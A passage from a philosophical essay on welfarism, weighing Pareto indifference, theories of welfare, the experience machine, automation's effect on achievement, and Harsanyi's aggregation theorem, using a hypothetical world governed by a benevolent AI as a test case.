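But it also makes unrestricted domain harder to accept. If an outcome is a complete description of a world, including how free everyone is, and freedom is part of welfare, then there may be only one correct list for each outcome. Profile *M* might then be impossible. Blackorby and colleagues note that with a single profile, Pareto indifference is enough for the theorem. They also note that the theorem then establishes little. If no two outcomes have the same list, Pareto indifference never applies, and someone could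 rank all the outcomes by the age of their parliaments and still satisfy the formal definition of welfarism.

### Worse for nobody

The case for premise 2 therefore depends on the reasons for accepting Pareto indifference. The usual reason is that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody. Blackorby and colleagues, who credit the idea to Robert Goodin, require a better outcome to be better for at least one person. Nobody is better off today than in World A, or the reverse, so neither outcome is better. They must then be equally good, unless they can't be ranked against each other. Even someone who thinks they can't be ranked would have to give up saying that World A is worse.

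Without this requirement, Blackorby and colleagues argue, we might recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and perhaps harm everybody. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), defends welfarism by examining its rivals. He accepts that things can be excellent of their kind, but thinks their excellence ultimately matters for ethics only if it makes somebody's life better. Roger Crisp and Andrew Moore, in *Welfarism in Moral Theory* (1996), likewise hold that only individual well-being fundamentally matters morally. Well-being is a natural place for explanations to stop. If someone asks why a free press matters, and we show her the lives it has saved or improved, she is unlikely to ask why those matter.

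Opponents of welfarism also have to explain cases in which everyone gains. Suppose the AI's rule makes World A worse than today by some definite amount, and everyone's welfare there then rises from 5 to 5.01. If that gain is too small to make up for the AI's rule, World A is still worse than today, even though all ten people are better off there. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that every non-welfarist way of assessing policies leads to verdicts like this. One could avoid them by using self-government only to break ties, but then a gain of 0.01 would be enough to justify abolishing self-government, which hardly anyone who cares about it would accept.

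This is a serious argument, but part of its force comes from assuming that people want what is better for them. Suppose all ten people in the improved World A would gladly return to a welfare level of 5 to govern themselves again, knowing that their lives would go worse. Giving them what they want would make every one of them worse off, but it seems odd to call it an empty gesture.

Ng distinguishes two kinds of welfarism, which have different implications here. On the first, the figures represent what people prefer, so self-government is better because everyone wants to go back to it. On the second, the figures represent how well people's lives go, so what people want matters only if getting it improves their lives. Premise 2 is welfarism of the second kind. Defending it means accepting that an outcome can be worse even though everyone affected is well informed and prefers it. People can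 sacrifice their own good for all sorts of causes, so this isn't absurd, but it is much less obvious than the principle that we shouldn't make everybody worse off for nothing.

Anyone who accepts premise 3 also faces what Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have a child now, whose welfare will be 3, or wait and have a different child, whose welfare will be 6. If they don't wait, the outcome is worse for nobody, because the child they have is glad to be alive and the other child never exists. But total welfare is lower than it could have been, so by premise 3 the outcome is worse. Someone who believes in total welfare therefore can't hold, without qualification, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody.

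She can restrict the principle to cases in which the same people exist either way, and the theorem assumes a fixed group. But a technology that altered where people lived, what work they did and whom they met would eventually change the identity of nearly everyone born. To compare those populations, she has to ignore who the people are and consider only their welfare levels, so that a population of ten people at level 5 is as good as any other ten at that level. That may be fair and impartial, but it needs its own defence, because few of the people in one future would exist in the other to be better or worse off.

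### Virtue, beauty and rights

The best-known counterexamples to welfarism hold welfare fixed and vary something else. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagined two universes containing equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is thoroughly virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. He thought the virtuous universe was obviously better.

As it stands, this is an objection to hedonism. A welfarist can agree with Ross by holding that being virtuous is part of having a good life, so people in the virtuous universe are better off. To test welfarism itself, we have to stipulate that everyone has a welfare level of 5 in both universes, whatever welfare includes. A welfarist may then reply that we prefer the virtuous universe because we know that cruel and dishonest people usually harm others. Ross expected a similar reply from hedonists. He answered that more disease in the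 virtuous universe could cancel out the extra pleasure its inhabitants gave one another, and that we would still think that universe better.

Ross's verdict is somewhat less obvious once disease is included. The virtuous people are ill while the vicious are healthy, and it isn't clear how virtue makes their world better if nobody's life is better on balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross held that virtue is always a greater good than pleasure, though he also counted pleasure as good in itself. If he was right, virtue could determine which of two worlds is better even when they differ in welfare. But World A would still be worse than today only if life under the AI made people less virtuous. Ross's example gives us no reason to value self-government in itself.

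In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore disputed Henry Sidgwick's claim that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that no human being would ever see, one with the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets they could think of, and the other just a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable. He admitted that in any real choice there would probably be something more important to do.

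Defenders of Sidgwick can reply that we can hardly imagine a sunset without imagining seeing it, so what we prefer may be the experience of seeing it. Moore himself was later inclined to think, in *Ethics* (1912), that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness.

Premise 2 is narrower than the claim Moore attacked. It concerns how good a world is *for humans*, and neither of his worlds contains any. A defender could accept that the beautiful world is better and add that it isn't better for anyone. This protects premise 2 from Moore's objection but makes it less useful, because someone who objects to World A could make the same distinction and say that it is as good for humans as today's world but still a worse world. To settle whether a world has gone well, and not only whether it has gone well for its inhabitants, defenders of the separation claim need the broader welfarism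 that Moore rejected.

Sen's cases are closer to politics, because they concern rights. In Blackorby and colleagues' version of his "liberal paradox", a woman wants to see a violent film and her friend doesn't. Each has the right to decide whether to go, but he fears that the film would harm her character, and she thinks it would help him face reality. His welfare and hers are 2 and 3 if only he goes, 1 and 2 if only she goes, and 3 and 1 if neither does.

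She is better off if she goes alone than if neither goes, so respecting her right means preferring that she go. He is better off if neither goes than if he goes alone, so respecting his right means preferring that neither go. It follows that her going alone is better than his going alone. But both of them are better off if he goes alone, so respecting both rights means preferring an outcome that is worse for both.

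Blackorby and colleagues conclude that such rights should be conditional. We give people control over their own choices partly because those choices usually affect them far more than anyone else, but here they don't. However, this makes a woman's right to see a film depend on how much her friends mind, which is roughly what many people think a right should prevent. Robert Nozick gave a better answer when he argued that rights determine who gets to make which choices and don't rank outcomes. A welfarist about outcomes can accept this, and let the friends do as they like even when the result is worse for both.

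Another of Sen's examples, from a different 1979 paper, is harder for welfarists to answer. A poor and hungry man has a welfare level of 40 and a rich man has a level of 100. If the rich man gives up some of his food, the poor man rises to 70 and the rich man falls to 80. Most welfarists would call this an improvement, because both the total and the level of the worst-off have risen. Suppose instead that the rich man keeps his food, but the poor man is a sadist and tortures him, which leaves them at the same levels as the transfer would. Pareto indifference implies that the torture is exactly as good an outcome as the transfer, and therefore also an improvement. Sen concluded that we should give up Pareto indifference.

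Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror at torture rests on what we know about it. Victims suffer terribly, often for years afterwards, but the example requires torture to harm the victim no more than losing some food would, and to benefit the torturer as much as decent nutrition would. No reasonable government would let one named man torture another, and a general permission to torture would have disastrous effects. They add that if the torture left the two men at welfare levels of 71 and 81, anyone who still preferred the transfer of food would be preferring an outcome that is worse for both.

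This is a good reason to distrust a strong reaction to an impossible case, but it doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken. Many people would still object after accepting every figure, because of what one man has done to the other. A welfarist like Ng can agree with them that the torture is wrong and deny only that it makes the outcome worse.

Both replies apply to World A, but one works better than the other. Rulers who can't be removed have so often treated people badly that people have learned to fear them, and that fear may well persist even when we stipulate that the AI will never mistreat anyone. It is harder to treat the objection as one about a wrongful act, because the AI might have come to power in an honest vote and treated everyone impeccably since. Someone who still objects to its position is objecting to the state of affairs itself, which requires rejecting Pareto indifference.

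## What welfare includes

Two people who accept that everyone in World A has a welfare level of 5 under the AI's rule may have very different lives in mind. One may picture people who feel as cheerful as before, while the other may picture people who have lost most of their say over how they live but gained enough of something else to make up for it.

The meaning of the separation claim depends on what welfare includes. If welfare is pleasure, the claim is that power, work and custom matter only through how they make people feel. If welfare includes autonomy, a person can be worse off under the AI without ever feeling it, and someone who accepts the claim can then agree with much of what its opponents wanted to say.

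### Three theories of welfare

Jeremy Bentham held the simplest version of hedonism, in which welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates a problem for this view with the example of a soul waiting in heaven to be born. She can choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life, or the faintly pleasant life of a barely sentient oyster for as long as she likes. If Bentham was right, she should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that some pleasures are higher in quality, so that no amount of the lower kind can match them. Critics have long replied that if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure better, then pleasantness isn't all that counts.

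For a hedonist, a change in who governs affects welfare only if it changes how people feel. Fear of the AI and humiliation at having no say would lower total welfare, while relief at no longer having to follow politics would raise it. Greaves's secretly permanent dictatorship would make no difference to the total at the moment of the takeover, because its subjects would feel just as they did the day before.

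According to desire theories, people are better off to the extent that they get what they want. Economists came to favour this view because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices can be observed. But adding up satisfied desires has odd results. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply satisfies. On that count, getting addicted would be a benefit, so some desire theorists give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. These desires can also rest on ignorance. A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may prefer to stay only because he doesn't know what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. This is a mild case of adaptive preferences, which people hold because their options were restricted. It leads other desire theorists to ask what people would want if they were fully informed.

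According to desire theories, people in World A lose welfare if they want to govern themselves, even if they don't know that they have stopped doing so. If they don't care who governs, the change doesn't reduce their welfare. This verdict depends on which desires count. Parfit also imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, and it is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Desire theorists who agree count only desires about one's own life, and it is unclear whether the desire for one's country to govern itself is one of those. If it is, the ten people who would gladly leave the improved World A to govern themselves again were never better off there, since going back is what they want most.

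Objective-list theorists name several things besides pleasure and the satisfaction of desires that are good for people, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. Some of them, called perfectionists, add that these things are good because they develop human nature. The usual complaint is that the theory is elitist, since it implies that something can benefit a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which friendship or knowledge benefits people in its own right, but only if they enjoy it or want it. A list theorist who includes autonomy also has a reason not to force the other items on anyone.

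On a theory that lists the components of welfare, social structure can be part of welfare as well as a cause of it. If autonomy includes a share in public decisions, then losing that share is itself a loss of autonomy. Many structural changes still do not count in themselves, because hardly anyone's list includes the survival of a particular language or parliament, as opposed to what people get out of it.

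The table compares the theories on changes that leave everyone feeling exactly the same.

| Change | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | List with autonomy, achievement and friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly takes over public decisions | None | A loss for those who want self-government | A loss, if autonomy includes a share in public decisions |
| Machines impersonate people's friends | None | A loss for those who want real friends | A loss |
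| Machines secretly redo everybody's work | None | A loss for those who want their own work to count | A loss |
| An old language dies out | None | A loss for those who wanted it to survive | None in itself |

### One exchange and several verdicts

Suppose machines take over most work and most decisions, and a woman's pleasure rises from 5 to 7. Her autonomy and achievement, scored together for the moment, fall from 5 to 3. If pleasure has weight *p*, and autonomy and achievement have the remaining weight, her welfare is

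*W* = *p* × (pleasure) + (1 − *p*) × (autonomy and achievement),

and the exchange alters it by 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. She gains if pleasure has more than half the weight and loses if it has less.

| View | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (*p* = 1) | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| A list with two equal items (*p* = ½) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A list with three equal items (*p* = ⅓) | 5 | 4⅓ | −⅔ |
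| A list with a minimum of 4 for autonomy and achievement | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The woman's life is the same in the two middle rows. But if autonomy and achievement are listed as separate goods, each weighted equally with pleasure, together they carry two thirds of the weight, and what looked like no change becomes a loss. This is slightly awkward for list theorists, because it means that equal weighting is not neutral and depends on how finely they divide the list.

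A desire theorist can't fill in a row without knowing what the woman wants. She has gained if she is fully informed and prefers her new life, and lost if she would rather return to her old one.

The last row represents the view that autonomy has a minimum that pleasure cannot make up for. It uses one of many possible rules. Her welfare is the average of the two equal items as long as autonomy and achievement are at 4 or above. Below 4, her welfare can be no higher than her score for them, so it would be 3 even if her pleasure rose to 70. With a minimum of 2, the same exchange would leave her welfare unchanged. The rule can impose a large penalty for a tiny change. If her pleasure is at 7 and her autonomy and achievement slip from 4 to 3.9, her welfare falls from 5.5 to 3.9. A defender could make the penalty increase gradually, but would still have to say where it begins.

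In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. This goes further than saying people need a minimum of autonomy. He imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people can about their jobs, partners and votes, until it no longer makes sense for them to decide for themselves. He compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't look after her own interests.

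Krook's main argument concerns the "happy slave", whom defenders of slavery in the American South invoked to show that slaves had no need of freedom. Krook replies by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But if the slaves were unhappy, a hedonist can condemn slavery as readily as Krook can, and we learn nothing from the example about how autonomy compares with real happiness. To compare them, we would have to imagine a slave who was really happy, which Krook thinks no slave could be. Many people would still call that slave's life a bad one, which gives some support to the idea that a good life requires some minimum of autonomy. It gives much weaker support to the idea that no loss of autonomy can be compensated. People regularly give up small amounts of autonomy to employers, doctors and navigation apps without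 ruining their lives.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh the parts of a life against one another like this. T. M. Scanlon argued that giving up comfort now for the sake of health later feels like a sacrifice, and that no general account of well-being shows the gain cancelling the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a visit to the dentist feels more like weighing pain now against pain later, and that people do compare a well-paid job with living near their friends. People do make such comparisons, but the figures in the table are more precise than any real judgement would be, since nobody who takes the job could say whether her friendships had gone down by 2 or by 3.

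If all ten people in today's world went through the woman's exchange, a list theorist who gives two items equal weight would put the total at 50 both before and after. Together, the ten would have gained 20 points of pleasure and lost 20 points of autonomy and achievement, and some of them might have refused if asked. By premise 1, the world has still gone well, because its total has not fallen. A welfarist can fairly reply that every total hides exchanges, and that the purpose of a total is to combine things. But the verdict then depends on the weights, so two people can accept all four premises, agree on every fact about the ten lives, and still disagree about whether the world has gone well.

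Critics also risk counting autonomy twice. Suppose a critic accepts the two equally weighted items, and so accepts that the woman is at 5, but then subtracts another point because she has lost autonomy. Her score for autonomy and achievement fell by 2, which at a weight of one half has already lowered her welfare by a point. The critic has two consistent ways to object. One is to argue that autonomy deserves more weight, in which case the woman was never at 5. The other is to hold that self-government matters apart from any benefit to the people who have it, and reject premise 2. Anyone who objects to World A on grounds of domination faces the same choice. Domination here means subjection to a power that can interfere in one's choices and that one cannot control. If the figures are purely hedonistic, the problem doesn't arise, because they don't include autonomy.

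### The experience machine

Hedonists avoid these puzzles about weights by counting only one item. The best-known objection to hedonism comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know you were in the tank. Every two years you would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose your next experiences. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out and look after them. In a later version, from 1989, you plug in for life.

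Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. We also want contact with something deeper than what people have constructed. The argument against hedonism is as follows.

- E1: Life on the machine would contain far more pleasure than an ordinary life.
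- E2: If hedonism is true, plugging in is therefore better for a person than staying out.
- E3: The great majority of reasonable people would rather stay out.
- E4: The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
- E5: The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality really is good for them in itself.

Hedonism is then false, and so is any other theory on which only states of mind contribute to welfare. Earlier versions of the argument went straight from what people value to what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this is invalid, because most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily mistaken. E4 and E5 make the argument an inference to the best explanation, which is more respectable but easier to attack with data. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) argue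 in *Freebie Problem* that most people don't prefer reality once the scenario is free of distractions, and that even when they do, contact with reality isn't the best explanation.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each of three scenarios, to imagine learning that they had always been on the machine and to say whether they would unplug. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% would have unplugged. Half would have done so if they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% if they were really in a maximum-security prison. The 13%, which is sometimes reported as his general result, represents three of the 24 students given the prison scenario.

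De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He reasoned that if people cared about reality itself, far more of them would have wanted to return to it. But Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that making the machine the status quo only turns the bias in its favour. The students who unplugged would also have lost everyone they knew, which is a reason to stay that has nothing to do with bias or pleasure. The sample was also very small. When 12 out of 24 people choose something, the true proportion could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

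Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias altogether. He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality, but about a third of them gave reasons that the scenario had excluded, such as the fear that the machine would break down. In his least biased scenario, 77 students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed his time on the machine far more. About 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

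So the majority for reality disappeared, but most of the change was not due to the status quo. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of the roughly 40-point difference to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

His newer surveys suggest that much of what people want from reality is contact with other people, which a list theorist could classify as friendship. When 140 Americans considered a permanent place on a machine, 42% thought accepting it would be best for them. He told 101 others that all their family and friends had already accepted places on separate machines, so they would have no further contact with them whether or not they accepted. In that group, the proportion was 68%.

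In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants chose pleasure when it came from a machine and 53% when it came from a pill. One objection, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the pill changes only how people feel about the world, not how they perceive it. Someone who takes it still has real friends and a real job. She gives up feelings that fit her circumstances, which is a different and perhaps smaller sacrifice than the machine requires.

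In Nozick's and Weijers's scenarios, the machine offers more pleasure than reality does, so a person could choose it while thinking that reality is valuable too. To remove that possibility, Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality. Participants could not answer that the two options were equally good, as a hedonist should, but Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. Weijers and Nicholls call the trouble with such cases the "freebie problem". If choosing reality means giving up no happiness, anyone who is less than completely certain that hedonism is true has reason to choose it, just in case.

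The experiments seriously weaken E3 and E4. They don't vindicate hedonism, because most of the results are what we would expect if people care somewhat about reality but will give it up for enough pleasure or to avoid a bad enough life. We also can't use them to set the weight *p* in the formula above, because similar questions yield 16%, 42% or 68% for the machine depending on who answers and on the details of the scenario. Philosophers seem only slightly more consistent than everybody else.

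*The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) questions the assumption that Nozick's case is a problem only for hedonists. Desire theorists often make this assumption because people who want to write a novel don't get what they want by hallucinating one. But some people do want to plug into the machine, and a simple desire theory implies that they would be better off if they did.

De Brigard (2025) has since restated his argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion as another possible cause of people's reluctance. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This is good evidence that an artificial setting need not make a life empty. It is less relevant to Nozick's argument, because people in Second Life know where they are and spend much of their time with one another.

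### When machines do everything better

Nozick considered whether a better machine might satisfy us. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves. He found something wrong with all of the machines, and he was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us".

If machines did all useful work better than people, life would be rather like life with a result machine, since houses would be built and patients would recover whatever anybody did. The difference is that everyone would know the machines were responsible. A hedonist would say that welfare had risen if people enjoyed themselves more. An objective list theorist who values achievement would also have to ask how much of it was left, and whether people could achieve things outside useful work.

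Bernard Suits described such a world in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper of Aesop's fable. Machines that respond to thought supply every material good. Nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have discovered everything there is to know. People no longer have any reason to work, do research or even help one another, because nobody needs anything. They can still play games. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that stop her from carrying it there, because otherwise there would be no golf. If someone in this utopia misses carpentry and builds a house by hand, although the machines would have supplied one, he is playing a game too.

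Suits thought that a life of playing games was the ideal of existence, but he gave the Grasshopper a troubling vision of its downfall. In the vision, the carpenters and researchers decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They have lost the belief that anything depends on them, and they can recover it only by deceiving themselves. They begin to tell themselves that handmade houses are better and that old scientific problems need solving again, and in the end they ban the machines.

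In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka explains why games are worth playing by arguing that achievement is valuable partly because it is difficult. Difficult activities, in his view, tend to involve many steps that a person has to fit together in pursuit of a goal, even if the goal itself is trivial. Checkmating an opponent in chess makes no difference to the world, but planning the attack and carrying it out may be a real achievement. On this account, much achievement could survive automation, because a game's difficulty comes from its rules and not from anyone's needs.

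However, if achievement includes the value of what a person brings about, its score should fall, though perhaps not very far. A researcher who finds a cure today does something difficult and also saves lives. Once a machine can find the cure in seconds, working it out by hand is still difficult but no longer saves lives.

Chess supports Hurka to some extent. Computers have been better than the best human players for decades, and people still play, study and admire the game. But chess players also have lives in which other people need them, so the example is poor evidence about how they would fare if chess, or something like it, were all they had.

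In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm consider an earlier stage, when people still have jobs but machines do more and more of the hard parts. Philosophers had already worried about responsibility gaps, which open when an autonomous machine does harm and nobody is to blame. An achievement gap is the reverse, a good result for which no human deserves much credit. For example, a radiologist whose job has become approving a system's diagnoses may accomplish less and less while her hospital cures more patients than ever. On their account, achievement depends on a person's own contribution and effort as well as on the value of the result, so better results don't close the gap. They think achievement gaps threaten one of the main things that make work meaningful.

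People could look for achievement outside their jobs. Danaher argued for this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomed the end of paid work and defended a future of games and virtual worlds, partly modelled on Suits's utopia. Such a future would give the radiologist challenges that require skill, but she would have no patients who depend on her.

It is hard to know how much to regret a loss of usefulness, since being useful requires that somebody lacks something. A radiologist who wished for more cancer so that her work would matter again would have the wrong priorities, because her patients' health is worth far more than her sense of purpose. A welfarist can record a large gain for the patients and a smaller loss for her, but shouldn't leave out the loss just because its cause was welcome.

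In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes losing one's job, which still leaves plenty of purposeful things to do, from a deeper redundancy in which even leisure activities lose their point. People exercise to stay healthy, but in a technologically mature world a pill could keep them healthy. They study to learn things, but a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. Machines might even look after their children better than they could. People would then lose the ordinary kind of purpose that comes from making an effort because something they care about depends on it.

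He first proposes replacing purpose with pleasure, of which there could be an enormous amount, and with richer and more varied experience. He then adds activities that people do for their own sake. None of these restores purpose, but people can also create purposes artificially by adopting goals that nobody else can achieve for them. For example, a woman whose goal is to climb a mountain on foot can't achieve it by taking a helicopter.

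The most interesting replacements come from culture and relationships. Suppose a man has promised his grandmother that he will sing at her birthday. Even if a machine could sing better, he would have to sing himself to keep his promise. Honouring the dead or carrying on a tradition may also require particular people to do it themselves. This partly answers the carpenters' complaint in Suits's story, because the grandmother's wish makes the man's effort necessary without any self-deception. The answer is weaker if she asked him to sing only to give him something to do.

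Technology could also alter people's minds so that they never felt bored or useless. A hedonist would consider the problem solved, but a list theorist would see another exchange like the woman's, in which pleasure rises while the other scores stay low.

Purposes of Bostrom's kind also depend on people being able to set their own goals and make commitments to one another. Krook predicts that this capacity will fade as people leave more decisions to AI. He argues that they will lose the skills of deciding, thinking critically and caring for others, even if the AI acts in their interests. This is still a prediction, which he supports partly by analogy with the way factories deskilled workers during the industrial revolution. If he is right, autonomy and achievement will tend to fall together, because people who let an assistant choose their goals may not care much about reaching them.

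## Adding up welfare across people

Premise 3 makes World B better than today, because nine people rising from 5 to 6 outweigh one person falling from 5 to 0.

Anyone who objects to that can fairly ask why we should add up welfare at all. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each individual. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never tried to justify summing these effects rather than combining them in some other way.

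### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem concerns prospects, meaning possible outcomes together with their probabilities. It relies on expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number called its utility. One prospect is better than another exactly when the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, is greater. For a fixed group of people, Harsanyi assumes roughly the following:

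- H1: How good prospects are for each person follows expected utility theory.
- H2: How good prospects are overall follows it too.
- H3: If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call H3 "ex ante Pareto" because it applies before anyone knows how things will turn out. The conclusion is that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities, *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ.

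*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Bob, each with a utility scale from 0 (the worst outcome for that person) to 1 (the best). Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*, and set *V*(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, heads puts Ann at *a* and Bob at *b*, and tails leaves both at 0. In the second, heads puts Ann at *a* and leaves Bob at 0, while tails puts Bob at *b* and leaves Ann at 0.
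2. Ann has a half chance of *a* and a half chance of 0 in either toss, and Bob has the same chances of *b* and 0. By H3, the tosses are equally good.
3. By H2, the value of a toss is the average value of its two outcomes. So *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*).
4. The scale makes *a* for certain exactly as good for Ann as a chance *a* of 1 and otherwise 0. Bob is at 0 throughout, so by H3 and H2, *V*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *V*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob.

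Overall value is therefore Ann's utility times one constant plus Bob's utility times another. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi didn't state until 1992.

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's welfare gets. If the tenth woman's welfare counted double, today would score 55 and World B 54. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the units of utility mean something in themselves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding the principle that outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

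### Objections to the assumptions

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1. Then the first coin toss leaves Ann and Bob equally well off however the coin lands, while the second always gives one of them the best outcome and the other the worst. People who think inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss, although it isn't better for either Ann or Bob. Greaves grants that they have a principled reason to reject H3.

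The economist Peter Diamond objected to H2 in 1967. Suppose two patients equally need the only available kidney. Tossing a coin seems better than just giving the kidney to one of them. But if the outcome is equally good whichever patient gets it, H2 implies that the toss is no better, because the average of two equal values is the same value.

John Broome answers by describing the outcomes more fully, since getting a kidney in a fair lottery is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. This saves H2 but leaves open whether fairness is part of welfare. If unfair treatment makes a patient's life worse, the welfare figures already include it. If it doesn't, two outcomes with the same welfare can differ in value, and premise 2 is false. World B, for example, has a total of 54 whether the woman at 0 was picked by a fair lottery or by an official who disliked her.

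H3 is also less attractive when people disagree about the probabilities. Two rivals may both welcome a contest because each is confident of winning. H3 would then count the contest as an improvement even if it ruins the loser. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are settled, to this sort of uncertainty.

### What the utilities measure

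A different objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's utilities come from a ranking of gambles and need not measure welfare. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Total utility then falls from 10 × √5, or about 22.4, today to 9 × √6, or about 22.0, in World B, even though total welfare rises. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so it doesn't establish premise 3 by itself.

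It does connect risk with inequality, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think is significant in its own right. Suppose a woman whose welfare is 5 is offered a gamble with the odds of World B, nine chances in ten of rising to 6 and one in ten of falling to 0. If her utility equals her welfare, the gamble is good for her, because her expected welfare would be 5.4. If her utility is the square root of her welfare, the gamble has an expected utility of about 2.20 and staying at 5 has a utility of about 2.24, so she should decline. Anyone who accepts H1, H2, H3 and equal weights has to give the same verdict on World B as on the gamble.

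Getting from there to premise 3 requires what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected welfare is higher. This implies that a coin toss between doubling your welfare and losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. The theorem and equal weights together imply that everyone's good must involve the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality seems special because it is symmetrical. Symmetry seems a weak reason to favour neutrality, and one could equally conclude from this shared attitude that one of the assumptions is wrong.

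Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, calling the whole dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". If one box is "twice the size" of another, it may have twice the side length or twice the volume. She argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to choose the scale on which welfare and utility coincide.

If she is right, then in the figures for World B, the fact that 5 is five sixths of the way from 0 to 6 just means that 5 for certain is as good for a person as a five-in-six chance of 6 and a one-in-six chance of 0. Somebody appalled by World B may well think those odds terrible, and on Harsanyi's scale should then say that the table's numbers are wrong and that the total may really have fallen. This keeps premise 3, but it turns most of the moral disagreement into disagreement about what the figures should be.

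Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer Sen without making welfare depend on gambles. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and show that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that ranking's sum. But someone who doubts that welfare should be summed will not accept the ranking.

### Priority, equality and having enough

Summing the square roots of people's welfare is one version of the priority view, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit named the view in *Equality or Priority?*. He assumed that each extra unit of welfare is an equal benefit to whoever gets it, so the view differs from the familiar point that money does more for the poor. On the priority view, a rise from 9 to 10 matters more than a rise from 99 to 100, even though both benefit the person equally.

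Prioritarians care about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

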